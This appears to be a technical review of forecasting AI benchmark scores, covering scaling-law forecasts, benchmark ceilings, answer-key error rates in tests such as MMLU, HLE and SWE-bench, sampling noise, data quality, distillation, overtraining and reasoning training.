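| Observational scaling laws (Ruan and colleagues) | Preregistered | Other benchmark scores | BIG-Bench tasks and GSM8K, 20 open base models | Up to 4 months | Described as accurate on BIG-Bench and reasonable on GSM8K, weaker for plain prompting |
| Observational scaling laws, new fits (Ruan and colleagues) | Backtest | Other benchmark scores | GPQA, MATH, BBH | None | Described as reasonable and smaller than with compute |
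| Capability boundary (Zhang and colleagues) | Backtest | Pretraining compute | Share of later models below the boundary, six benchmarks | About 3 months | 2.2 points from the intended 98% |
| Model ladder (Bhagia and colleagues) | Backtest | Small runs of nearly the same recipe | Eight benchmarks, two OLMo 2 models | None | At most 2.1 points on four benchmarks, 6.9 on average on the other four |
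| Date to Elo to benchmark (Pimpale and colleagues) | Backtest | Release date, past Elo ratings and scores | Six leaderboard benchmarks, frontier models | As little as 2 months | 9.5 points (root-mean-square) |
| Date to Elo to benchmark (Pimpale and colleagues) | Published forecast | Release date, past Elo ratings and scores | Best agents on SWE-bench Verified | 11 months | −6.1 points |
| Date to Elo to benchmark (Pimpale and colleagues) | Published forecast | Release date, past Elo ratings and scores | Best agents on Cybench | 11 months | +16 points |
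| Date to Elo to benchmark (Pimpale and colleagues) | Published forecast | Release date, past Elo ratings and scores | RE-Bench | 11 months | +0.40, where 1 is the expert level |
| Survey median (Epoch AI) | Published forecast | Human judgement | SWE-bench Verified, Cybench, OSWorld, FrontierMath | About a year | −7.1, +20, +12.6 and +0.7 points |
| Survey median (Epoch AI) | Published forecast | Human judgement | RE-Bench | About a year | +0.03 |
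| *AI 2027* (AI Futures Project) | Published forecast | Human judgement | SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | A few months | −10.5 points |
| ECI trend of 15 points a year | Calculation after the event | Past ECI values and dates | GPT-6 Astra | 9 months | +1.4 ECI points |

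## Ceilings, label errors and small test sets

A curve can fit every score so far and still badly mispredict the scores of stronger models, because scores from the lower half of an S-shaped curve contain almost no information about its ceiling. Mistakes in a benchmark's answer key can put the real ceiling below 100%, and scores on a test with few questions are noisy.

### Why early scores don't show the ceiling

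Suppose models trained with 10^23, 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP score 4.7%, 11.9% and 26.9%. A logistic curve with a floor of 0 and a ceiling of 100% passes through all three points. The curve

accuracy = 0.7·σ(1.08(log₁₀ C − 25) − 0.48)

has a ceiling of 70% and misses none of them by more than 0.3 percentage points. A curve with a ceiling of 35% misses them by at most 1.5 points. On a benchmark of 500 questions, each of those misses is smaller than one standard error, the typical size of chance variation in a score.

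| Training compute | Ceiling 100% | Ceiling 70% | Ceiling 35% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^23 FLOP | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.2% |
| 10^24 FLOP | 11.9% | 12.2% | 13.1% |
| 10^25 FLOP | 26.9% | 26.8% | 25.4% |
| 10^26 FLOP | 50% | 45% | 32% |
| 10^27 FLOP | 73% | 59% | 34% |
| 10^28 FLOP | 88% | 66% | 35% |

This is because σ(x) is close to e^x when x is well below zero. With a floor of 0, the curve L·σ(a + b·log₁₀ C) is then roughly L·e^a·e^(b·log₁₀ C), and the data determine only the product L·e^a. A forecaster who cuts L from 1 to 0.7 can compensate by adding ln(1/0.7), or about 0.36, to a. At 10^23 FLOP, a + b·log₁₀ C is −3.00 for the 100% curve and −2.64 for the 70% curve, which is the same difference of 0.36.

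More questions would not help much to distinguish those two curves at this stage. The largest gap between them over the first three models is 0.24 points, at 10^24 FLOP. A benchmark would need about 70,000 questions for that gap to be twice the standard error.

At 10^26 FLOP the gap is 5 points, and 400 questions would be enough to detect it if models lay exactly on a curve. But models deviate from the curve, and Pimpale and colleagues' direct forecasts from compute missed frontier models' scores by 11.9 points, so a single new model at 10^26 FLOP would not be enough to determine the ceiling.

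### Choosing a ceiling

A forecaster can fix the ceiling at 100%, estimate it from the scores or set it from an audit of the questions. In the example, if each score comes from 500 questions, the choice has these effects at 10^28 FLOP:

| Ceiling | Forecast | Approximate 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed at 100% | 88% | 78% to 94% |
| Fitted freely | Poorly determined | At least 35% to 94% |
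| Between 85% and 95%, from an audit | 77% to 85% | 70% to 90% |

The intervals allow for chance variation in the three scores but not for scatter between models, so real ones would be wider.

Fixing the ceiling at 100% gives the narrowest interval because the calculation treats a guess as a fact. If the ceiling is estimated from the scores instead, fitting software still returns a single best value, but small changes in the scores can change that estimate a lot. An interval that ignores this uncertainty will be much too narrow.

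Ruan and colleagues fixed the ceiling at 100%, as did Kearns. Zhang and colleagues let it take any value up to 100%. Van Adrichem and colleagues fixed it at 100% for curves of accuracy against model size at a given hint level, because accuracy should approach 100% as models grow. For curves of accuracy against hint level, they fitted the ceiling, because even a full hint may not be enough for a weak model to answer correctly.

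Scores may also level off because of the limits of the models of the time rather than those of the test. Zhang and colleagues estimated that, among models with 13 billion parameters, the 98th percentile score on MATH Level 5 rose from 3% at the start of their data to 94% at the end. A forecaster who mistook an early plateau in that period for the test's ceiling would have greatly underestimated later scores.

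### What a faulty question does to the score

An audit can at least show how many questions a capable model should be expected to fail. Write e for the share of faulty questions, q for a model's accuracy on the sound ones and r for the share of faulty questions on which its answer passes anyway. Then

score = (1 − e)·q + e·r

If 10% of the answers in a benchmark's key are wrong (e = 10%), a model that gets every other question right scores 90% when it matches none of the wrong answers (r = 0) and 93% when it matches 30% of them (r = 30%). The ceiling is therefore 1 − e only when r is 0.

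How often a model agrees with a faulty answer key depends on the kind of fault. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024) describes a logic question whose key marks (F ∧ L) ∧ ¬C correct and F ∧ L ∧ ¬C wrong, although the two formulas are equivalent. A model that understands the question and picks one of the two at random will match the key half the time.

A model is less likely to match a wrong answer key by luck when the question is free-form. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), about a technique in which one language model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each token. The task is to give the rate at which drafted tokens are accepted if both are the same model. The original answer was below 1, on the grounds that computations on real hardware have tiny numerical differences, but in theory the rate is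 exactly 1. A model could match that key only by making the same mistake as the question's author or by having seen the answer.

Programming benchmarks grade solutions with tests instead of an answer key. One SWE-bench Verified task is to change a tool that draws diagrams of Python code. The task's tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the task description, so a correct solution that gives the function a different name fails.

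### How common the errors are

Gema and colleagues had 14 experts check 100 randomly chosen questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects, 5,700 in total, and published them as MMLU-Redux. They found errors in more than 9% of these questions, including 57% of those in virology. After weighting the subjects by size, they estimate that 6.49% of all MMLU questions contain errors.

*About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports an early audit of HLE in which the research organisation FutureHouse checked only 321 questions, all text-only and in chemistry or biology. Published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers, supported about 50% and left room for interpretation on the remaining 20%. The contradicted answers are about 4% of HLE's 2,500 questions, so judging from this audit alone, the rate for the whole exam could be about 4% or much higher.

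Zhai and colleagues then went through all 2,500 questions. They accepted 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Some of the revised questions had a mistake only in the worked explanation, which doesn't affect the score. GPT-5.2 gained 38.0 points on the items with a corrected question or answer and 10.0 points on the whole text-only exam, which implies that these items make up about 26% of it. Gemini 3 Pro's gains imply the same share.

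The largest audits of programming benchmarks come from OpenAI. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) covers 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. OpenAI chose them because its o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%).

The 59.4% error rate applies only to the 138 tasks in the audit. The 82 flawed tasks are 16.4% of the full 500 in SWE-bench Verified. The audit did not review the other 362 tasks, but o3 could solve them reliably, so their tests must accept at least one solution. Those tests could still accept wrong solutions.

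OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* covers SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor that the company had recommended as a replacement. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, found 200 of them broken (27.4% of all 731), and a separate review by engineers found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation.

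FrontierMath had the highest error rate for a whole benchmark. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After human review, the 12 June update addressed errors in 42% of problems, correcting 135 and removing 12, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026).

| Benchmark | Items examined | Faulty share of those items | Faulty share of the whole benchmark |
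| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU | 5,700, random within each subject | More than 9% | 6.49% (estimate) |
| HLE (FutureHouse) | 321 in chemistry and biology | About 30% | At least 4% |
| HLE (Zhai and colleagues) | All 2,500 | Not given for scoring errors alone | About 26% of text-only questions (implied), others uncertain |
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 that o3 often failed | 59.4% | At least 16.4% |
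| SWE-bench Pro | 286 flagged by a filter | 70% or 87% | 27.4% or 34.1% |
| FrontierMath | All 350 | 42% | 42% |

The harder benchmarks have more errors, partly because hard questions are difficult for experts to check. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong or misleading* reports that HLE's reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question.

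The way HLE's organisers chose questions probably made this worse. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) describe the process in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. A first filter rejected any question that leading models could answer. A question with a wrong answer key tends to pass this filter, however easy it is, because the models' correct answers are marked wrong. Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong keys, and the models solve 80% of the sound ones. The filter keeps 190 sound questions and, if no model's answer matches a wrong key, all 50 with wrong keys. The error rate rises from 5% to 21% before any human reviewer sees the questions.

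The results on the corrected HLE questions fit this explanation. Grok 4.1 scored 43% on them and only 29% on the whole corrected exam, so the faulty questions seem to have been easier than the rest. But Zhai and colleagues also used AI models to check answers and suggest repairs, with experts making the final decision. If that made experts more likely to choose answers that models tend to give, the corrected scores would be too high.

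### Scores above the supposed ceiling

A model can score above 43% on the virology questions even though 57% of them are faulty. Many of the faults were unclear wording or a second correct option, and a model can still choose the keyed answer to such a question. Ten leading models that Gema and colleagues compared scored between 55% and 60%.

The errors also hid large differences in ability. Llama 3.1 405B ranked 16th in virology with 57%, but on the questions without errors it scored 93% and tied for first.

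On HLE, seven models gave the keyed answer to between 8% and 20% of the faulty questions before correction. With 26% of questions faulty, the ceiling of the original exam is roughly 76% to 79% if all the uncertain questions are sound. The two models with the highest overall scores also gave the keyed answer to faulty questions most often, so the ceiling could rise a little as models improve.

Scores on SWE-bench Verified have already passed its supposed ceiling. Of its 500 tasks, 82 are faulty, so a model that solved all the others and none of these would score 83.6%. Claude Opus 4.7's reported score is 87.6%. If it attempted all 500 tasks, it solved 438, including at least 20 of the faulty ones. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. OpenAI attributes some of this to models having seen the problems in training.

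On SWE-bench Pro, the best score was 80.3%, about 10 points above the 70% ceiling that a 30% error rate would suggest. Some of the "broken" tasks are too easy, because their tests let incomplete solutions pass. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agent review did so in 4.1%. Leaving those tasks out of the error rate raises the implied ceiling to only 75% to 77%, which is still below the best score. An error rate therefore can't set a hard limit on the forecast without an estimate of how often models pass the faulty tasks.

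A wrong ceiling also distorts the estimated rate of progress. The best SWE-bench Verified score rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before OpenAI's audit. With a ceiling of 100%, the logit of the score rose from 1.09 to 1.44, a gain of 0.35. With a ceiling of 83.6%, the same scores are 89.6% and 96.8% of the maximum, and the logit gain is about 1.25, which makes progress look more than three times as fast. Opus 4.7 later scored above 83.6%, so the faster estimate was probably too high.

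### Chance in small tests

Even with a perfect answer key, a score depends on which questions the test happens to contain and on luck in each attempt. If a model has probability p of answering a randomly drawn question correctly, its score on n independent questions has the standard error

√(p(1 − p)/n)

At p = 50%, this gives:

| Questions | Standard error | Value of one question |
| --- | --- | --- |
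| 30 | 9.1 points | 3.3 points |
| 43 | 7.6 points | 2.3 points |
| 500 | 2.2 points | 0.2 points |
| 2,500 | 1.0 point | 0.04 points |

A forecaster who knew a model's true ability exactly would still miss by about 9 points on a typical 30-question test. If the forecasting method has its own error of 5 points, the combined error is √(9.1² + 5²), or 10.4 points. A perfect method and one that is off by 5 points would therefore look almost the same if they were compared on only a handful of models.

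Running the test several times helps only with part of this. Suppose a model always solves 10 of the 30 problems, never solves another 10 and has an even chance on each of the rest. Its average is 50%, and the standard deviation between runs is 5.3 points. Averaging five runs reduces that to 2.4 points. But more runs on the same 30 problems can't correct for a lucky choice of problems, for example if the test contains a lot of geometry and the model is strong in geometry.

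FrontierMath Tier 4, the benchmark's hardest set, now has 43 problems. Epoch AI has made two public and normally reports scores on the other 41. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) gives Claude Fable 5 a score of 88% on Tier 4, which would be 36 of 41. A model that solved four more problems would score 97.6%, nearly 10 points higher.

### Scores close to 0% and 100%

Scores near 0% or 100% vary least by chance in percentage points, so they can look more precise than they are. The HLE consortium reports 2.7 ± 0.6% for GPT-4o and 25.3 ± 1.7% for GPT-5. On the logit scale, GPT-4o's interval is 0.46 wide and GPT-5's is 0.18. GPT-4o's score is therefore much less informative for fitting a sigmoid, despite its smaller error in percentage points.

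A small error Δp in a score p changes the logit by about Δp/(p(1 − p)). An error of one percentage point changes it by 0.04 at a score of 50% and by about 0.5 at 2% or 98%. On a test with 41 problems, going from 20 to 21 correct raises the logit by 0.10, going from 39 to 40 raises it by 0.72, and going from 40 to 41 makes it infinite.

An ordinary straight-line fit to logits gives all these points equal weight, so one lucky answer near the top or bottom can tilt the line. A binomial model fitted to the number of correct answers is safer because it accounts for the number of questions. It also handles scores of 0% and 100%, which a logit fit has to leave out or adjust. It doesn't correct a wrong ceiling, so an AI model held at 97% by faulty questions will still look less capable than it is.

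HLE's organisers selected questions that leading models had failed, so those models were bound to score low. The consortium warns that small changes near zero are not strong evidence of progress. A trend line that starts from those models starts too low and will probably be too steep.

### When the problem set changes

QbitAI (2026) reports in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that the best score on FrontierMath Tier 4 was about 5% at its launch in July 2025, and that GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% in September 2026. The two scores come from different sets of problems, because Epoch AI corrected 12 of the original 50 problems and removed 7 in June 2026, leaving 31 unchanged.

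Most of the rise must still be real. A score of 5% on the original set is two or three problems. Even if the model had also given the true answer to all 12 problems that Epoch AI later corrected, it would have solved only 14 or 15 of the current 43, or about a third. The starting score was therefore somewhere between 5% and 35%, compared with 97.6% at the end, but that range is far too wide for estimating a slope.

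The revision also raised the ceiling. On the original set, a model that solved every sound problem and matched none of the faulty answers would have scored 31 out of 50, or 62%. If a forecaster in 2025 had known this and predicted 60% for September 2026, the residual against Astra's 97.6% on the revised set would be +37.6 points, even though the forecast might have been nearly perfect for the original set.

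HLE shows the same effect. Seven models were tested on both versions, and correcting the questions raised their scores by 8 to 12 points but left their order essentially unchanged. Epoch AI also reports higher scores for all models on the new FrontierMath but similar rankings. A forecast of which model will do best may therefore still be right after a revision that makes a forecast of the scores wrong.

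Someone has to run a few of the same models on both versions of a benchmark to connect the two sets of scores. A latent-score model, such as the one behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, can then treat the versions as two benchmarks, each with its own difficulty and slope. Without those runs, a forecast for the first version has to be graded on that version, which Epoch AI has kept available.

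## Small models that score above their compute

A forecast from training compute can be far too low for a small model, even when the answer key is sound and the ceiling is well estimated. The estimate 6ND depends only on the number of parameters and training tokens, so a token of spam adds as much as a token from a good textbook. It also leaves out any compute a larger model used to write or filter the training text.

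Developers can also use a larger model more directly, through distillation. A small "student" model learns to match the probabilities that a larger "teacher" model gives to every possible next token, instead of learning only from the token that came next. Suppose a student with 1 billion parameters learns from a teacher with 10 billion, over 1 trillion tokens. Training the student takes 6 × 10^21 FLOP. Running the teacher on the same tokens, at 2 FLOP per parameter per token, takes another 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Counting only the student's 6ND therefore leaves out more than three quarters of this compute, and the total would be higher still if it included training the teacher.

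### Phi-1.5 and Llama 2 7B

Phi-1.5 is a model with 1.3 billion parameters that Microsoft trained largely on synthetic text. The list that Ruan and colleagues compiled allows two comparisons, one with a model of about the same compute and one with a model that has the same MMLU score:

| | OPT-1.3B | Phi-1.5 | Llama 2 7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compute (10^21 FLOP) | 1.40 | 1.17 | 84 |
| MMLU | 25.0% | 43.9% | 43.8% |
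| ARC-Challenge | 29.5% | 52.9% | 53.1% |
| Winogrande | 59.8% | 72.2% | 74.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 38.7% | 40.9% | 39.0% |
| HellaSwag | 54.5% | 63.8% | 77.7% |
| XWinograd | 54.4% | 51.1% | 75.5% |
| HumanEval | 0% | 34.1% | 12.8% |

Phi-1.5 matches Llama 2 7B on MMLU with about 1/72 of the compute, and it scores much higher on HumanEval. But it trails by 14 points on HellaSwag and scores barely above chance on XWinograd.

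Phi-1.5's compute efficiency depends on the test. An OPT model would need a little over three times Phi-1.5's compute to match its HellaSwag score. No OPT model comes close to its MMLU score, not even one with 60 times the compute. On XWinograd, OPT-350M, which used a third of the compute, scores slightly higher than Phi-1.5.

A small model that scores above what its compute predicts on only some tests may have trained on text that covered the subjects of those tests. Textbook-style text and programming exercises plausibly improve exam knowledge and coding more than they improve predictions of how everyday scenes continue, or skill in languages other than English. The model may also have learned the format of the questions from its training text, or some of the questions may have leaked into that text.

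*Textbooks Are All You Need II* (2023), the technical report on Phi-1.5, compares three models with 1.3 billion parameters each:

| | Filtered web text only | Phi-1.5 (no web text) | Both kinds of text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU | 30.9% | 37.6% | 37.9% |
| HellaSwag | 47.8% | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| HumanEval | 17.2% | 34.1% | 41.4% |

The MMLU and HellaSwag scores are lower than in Ruan and colleagues' list because the Phi researchers used different prompts and scoring. Compared with filtered web text, the Phi-1.5 data doubled the HumanEval score and added almost 7 points on MMLU but did not raise the HellaSwag score. The comparison controls for the number of parameters but not the amount of training. It is still fairly good evidence that the choice of data produced much of the uneven profile. Filtering seems to have helped too, since the model trained only on filtered web text beat existing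 models of similar size.

### Counting the teacher's work

Writing a model's training text can take a lot of compute. *Textbooks Are All You Need* (Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier model, Phi-1, with 1.3 billion parameters. It was trained on 6 billion tokens of selected web data and 1 billion tokens written by OpenAI's GPT-3.5. After further training on coding exercises, it scored 50.6% on HumanEval. OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-3.5. If it had 175 billion parameters, like GPT-3, writing the billion tokens took roughly 3.5 × 10^20 FLOP, about six times as much as one training pass over all 7 billion tokens.

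If we generously assume that a model of that size wrote all 150 billion tokens in Phi-1.5's training, the writing would take 5.3 × 10^22 FLOP. Counting that compute would shrink the gap between Phi-1.5 and Llama 2 7B from 72-fold to 1.6-fold. The uncounted compute could therefore explain much of why Phi-1.5 scored higher than expected on MMLU. It can't explain the XWinograd result, because a model with that much ordinary training compute would be expected to score far above chance.

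For distillation, adding the teacher's training compute to the student's is also too simple. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) predicts the student's loss from the student's parameter count, the number of tokens it learns from, and the teacher's parameter count and training tokens. A better teacher helps only up to a point, after which the student gets worse. The paper's explanation is that a stronger teacher's predictions are harder for a small student to imitate. A curve based on the combined compute would instead predict steady improvement as the teacher's compute grew.

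### Overtraining

A small model can also score well because its developer overtrained it, using many more tokens per parameter than would minimise the loss for the compute spent. Overtraining shifts compute from model size to data. Unlike improving data quality, it doesn't add compute that 6ND leaves out, because D includes the extra tokens.

Gadre and colleagues derive the effect from Hoffmann and colleagues' loss formula. Let M be the number of tokens per parameter. Since C = 6ND and D = MN, the model size is N = √(C/6M) and the data is D = √(CM/6). If the two exponents in the loss formula are equal, substituting these gives

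L(C, M) = E + (aM^η + bM^−η)·C^−η

where η is half the common exponent, and a and b are constants. The first term in the brackets grows with M because the model gets smaller, and the second shrinks because the model sees more data. The loss is lowest where the two are equal. With η = 0.15, moving away from that point at fixed compute has these effects:

| Tokens per parameter, relative to the optimum | Model size | Loss above E |
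| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 times | 1/2 | 2% higher |
| 10 times | about 1/3 | 6% higher |
| 100 times | 1/10 | 25% higher |

Overtraining alone should therefore lower a model's scores at fixed compute, though moderate overtraining lowers them very little. Developers accept the loss because the cost of running a model is roughly proportional to its size.

The formula also implies that models with different values of M follow parallel lines when the loss above E is plotted against compute on logarithmic axes. Gadre and colleagues found this pattern in models with 20 to 640 tokens per parameter. They predicted the loss of a model with 1.4 billion parameters, trained on 900 billion tokens, to within 0.7% from runs that used 1/300 of its compute. Their forecast of the model's average error rate over 17 tasks had a relative error of 3.6%. Within one recipe, a forecaster can therefore allow for overtraining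 by entering parameters and tokens separately, as Krajewski and colleagues do when they predict accuracy directly.

### Llama 3 8B and Llama 2 70B

Two of Meta's models show why overtraining and data quality are easy to confuse. Llama 3 8B was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or 1,875 per parameter, and Llama 2 70B on 2 trillion, or 29 per parameter. Training them took similar amounts of compute, 7.2 × 10^23 and 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP respectively, but the smaller model needs about a ninth as much compute to process each token.

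*Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate Hoffmann and colleagues' results, gives the constants of their formula:

L = 1.693 + 406.4/N^0.339 + 410.7/D^0.285

If both models had learned from the same kind of data, Llama 3 8B would have a loss of about 1.94 and Llama 2 70B about 1.91, so the smaller model should be slightly worse on everything.

Loss also gives a rough estimate of the scores, because models trained on the same data tend to have the same accuracy at the same loss. Llama 2 7B has a predicted loss of 2.01, so a loss of 1.94 is about 64% of the way from the 7B model's loss to the 70B model's. The middle column below gives the score at that point on a straight line between the two models' scores, which is what an 8-billion-parameter model might have reached if trained on 15 trillion tokens of Llama 2's data.

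| | Llama 2 70B | Estimate for an 8B model on Llama 2 data | Llama 3 8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU | 69.8% | 60% | 66.5% |
| HellaSwag | 87.3% | 84% | 82.0% |
| Winogrande | 83.7% | 80% | 77.1% |
| XWinograd | 82.5% | 80% | 80.1% |
| HumanEval | 29.9% | 24% | 38.4% |

The differences between the last two columns roughly measure the contribution of better data and other changes in the recipe. The gains are about 6 points on MMLU and 15 on HumanEval, with no gain on the three commonsense tests. Phi-1.5 shows a similar but stronger pattern.

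The individual estimates could easily be several points off. Hoffmann and colleagues' constants may not fit Meta's models, and *Chinchilla Scaling* disputes the constants. It estimates 2,085 for the one they put at 410.7, with a standard error of about 1,300. The way researchers count parameters seems to matter less, since *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) reports that the key results hold under three ways of counting them.

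### Fine-tuning an overtrained model

Gadre and colleagues tested only base models, so they left open how overtraining affects a model after post-training. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, found a case where it did harm. They applied the same kind of instruction tuning to copies of OLMo-1B, an open model with about 1 billion parameters, from different points in its pretraining. The base model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens, but after tuning, the 3-trillion-token version did up to 3% worse at following instructions than the 2.3-trillion-token version, and about 2% worse on standard benchmarks. It performed at the level of a model with half as much pretraining.

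The copies came from a single run, so they also differed in their learning rate when pretraining stopped. To remove this difference, the researchers trained much smaller models from scratch, each with a complete learning-rate schedule. When they added random noise of a fixed size to the parameters, the models with longer pretraining lost more of their ability. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate had a similar effect. Longer pretraining improves the base model but makes it more fragile, and past some point the added fragility can outweigh the improvement.

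Springer and colleagues did not see the decline in 7-billion-parameter OLMo models trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. That is at most about 430 tokens per parameter, compared with about 3,000 for OLMo-1B, so the result doesn't show that larger models avoid the decline. The effect is small compared with the errors in most compute curves. It matters to forecasters mainly because a curve fitted to base models can predict a gain from extra tokens even when they make the tuned model worse.

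### Capability per parameter

In *Densing Law of LLMs*, Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024) measure how much capability developers fit into a model of a given size. They fit a curve in two steps, the second of which predicts score from loss. They use small reference models trained with one recipe, and add existing open models for the second step. They then calculate how many parameters a reference model would need to match a given model's score. The model's density is that number divided by its actual parameter count, so a 3-billion-parameter model that scores like a 6-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 2.

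Among 29 open base models, the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months. For example, MiniCPM-1-2.4B, released about four months after Mistral 7B, matched it with 35% of the parameters. At that rate, a curve of accuracy against model size would be out of date within months.

Part of this trend comes from overtraining, because the calculation compares each model with reference models trained on 1 trillion tokens. With Hoffmann and colleagues' constants, a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens has the same loss as one with 53 billion parameters and 1 trillion tokens. The smaller model's density would therefore be 6.6 without any improvement in the data, and the trend takes nine months to raise density by that factor. Xiao and colleagues fitted their own constants, so the exact number would differ, but density clearly reflects both longer training and better training.

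The five benchmarks behind the trend test knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming, and Xiao and colleagues warn that other benchmarks would give a different rate. Results for Phi-1.5 and Llama 3 8B suggest that growth might be slower on commonsense tests. Xiao and colleagues also found that smaller models made by pruning (removing parts of a trained model) or distillation usually had a lower density than the original. So a forecaster shouldn't assume that a distilled model will score unusually well for its size.

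### The attainable score at 13 billion parameters

Zhang and colleagues estimate how the upper edge of the scores depends on size and release date together. For each benchmark, they model the 98th percentile q as

logit(q) = α + βx + φ(t) + δg + θxg

where x is the logarithm of the parameter count, φ(t) is a smooth trend over time, and g is 0 for early models and 1 for late ones. The effect of size is β in the early period and β + θ in the late one. At 13 billion parameters, the fitted values are:

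| | Earliest | Latest | Effect of size, early | Effect of size, late |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH Level 5 | 0.03 | 0.94 | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.15 | 0.52 | 0.00 | 0.47 |

Small models scored near the top of the mathematics test but only about halfway up the knowledge test. Zhang and colleagues conclude that knowledge still depends on the size of the base model and that post-training doesn't remove larger models' advantage.

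This is consistent with the late size coefficient being higher for mathematics, because the coefficients apply to logits and mathematics scores have little room left to rise. If x is a natural logarithm, going from 13 to 70 billion parameters raises the late boundary from 94% to 98% on MATH Level 5 and from 52% to about 70% on MMLU-Pro.

These figures don't measure progress at fixed compute. A recent 13-billion-parameter model has probably been trained on many more tokens than an early one, so the time trend includes the effect of those extra tokens as well as better data and reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues also caution that their saturation plots reflect which models people submitted and how far developers targeted the benchmarks. Still, progress differs enough between the two tests that someone who adjusted an old size curve by the progress in mathematics would greatly overestimate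 small models' scores on MMLU-Pro.

### Correcting the forecast

One remedy is to give each model family its own term in the compute curve, but this can go wrong when the family has only one earlier member. Suppose a forecaster fits a curve to the MMLU scores of Llama 2 7B and 70B, with a floor of 25%, and applies it to Phi-2, which was trained with 19 times the compute of Phi-1.5. The forecast is 34%, which is 24 points below the actual score of 57.9%. Shifting the curve to pass through Phi-1.5's score raises the forecast to 77%, which is 19 points too high because Phi's scores rose more slowly with compute than Llama 2's.

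A data-quality variable would be more general, but outsiders rarely know what text a developer used. A single quality score would also not be enough, because the Phi-1.5 data were much better than filtered web text for programming but no better for HellaSwag.

Adding the teacher's compute makes the accounting fairer, but the forecaster must decide how much of the teacher's training to include. If a teacher took 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train and served 100 students, each student's share could be anything from 3 × 10^21 FLOP to the full amount. Compute the teacher uses to generate text also may not raise the student's scores as much as the same amount used for training.

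Observational scaling laws avoid these choices by predicting from a model's other scores, but one score is not enough. If Llama 2 7B is chosen as a guide from Phi-1.5's MMLU score alone, the average error on the other six tests in the first table is 10.6 points. Using OPT-1.3B, which has similar compute, gives an average error of 14.1 points. Several input scores can represent an uneven profile better if at least one comes from a test that resembles the target. For example, no combination of English exam and programming scores would have shown that Phi-1.5 was close to guessing on XWinograd.

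## Reasoning training and computation at test time

Developers can also raise a model's scores after pretraining by training it to reason at length before it answers. This often takes very little compute compared with pretraining, so scores can rise while the estimate of training compute barely changes. The score also depends on how much the model reasons during the test.

### What reasoning training adds

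Reasoning training usually uses reinforcement learning (RL) on problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes several solutions to each problem, and each solution earns a reward of 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) describes a common version, which then compares each reward with the average reward for that problem.

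Suppose 4 of 16 solutions are correct. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so a correct solution gets a weight of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = 1.73 and a wrong one gets −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. Training makes the correct solutions more likely and the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to these weights. If all 16 solutions are wrong, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

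Solutions tend to get longer during this training, and Khatri and colleagues had to cut off the longest ones. A longer solution gives the model more steps of computation before it answers. The model runs those steps at test time, so they don't count as training compute.

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of the base model Qwen3-14B: one with RL on mathematics problems, one with RL on mathematics and coding problems, and one to imitate correct solutions written by a larger reasoning model, Qwen3-32B.

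| Training after pretraining | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench | IFEval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 75.5% | 14.3% | 42.4% | 29.4% | 66.2% |
| RL on mathematics | 87.4% | 33.1% | 47.3% | 35.3% | 59.6% |
| RL on mathematics and coding | 88.3% | 46.2% | 49.7% | 36.7% | 56.7% |
| Imitating solutions | 87.7% | 63.0% | 56.1% | 18.8% | 22.0% |

MATH500 is a set of 500 competition problems, and LiveCodeBench tests programming. All four versions have the same pretraining compute, but their AIME scores range from 14% to 63%.

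Adding the later training to the compute estimate would not help. The mathematics RL took 200 steps, each with 512 problems and 16 solutions per problem of at most 16,384 tokens, for a total of at most 2.7 × 10^10 tokens. Generating each token takes 2 operations per parameter and training on it takes 6, so the total is about 3 × 10^21 FLOP. If Qwen3-14B was pretrained on 15 trillion tokens, as Llama 3 8B was, this RL added only about 0.2% to its training compute.

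On a compute curve where ten times the compute raises a score from 30% to 50%, going from 14.3% to 33.1% would take about 19 times the compute, and going from 14.3% to 63.0% would take about 550 times. The imitation training used at most about 8 × 10^19 FLOP, even less than the RL, but that figure excludes the compute the larger model used to write the solutions.

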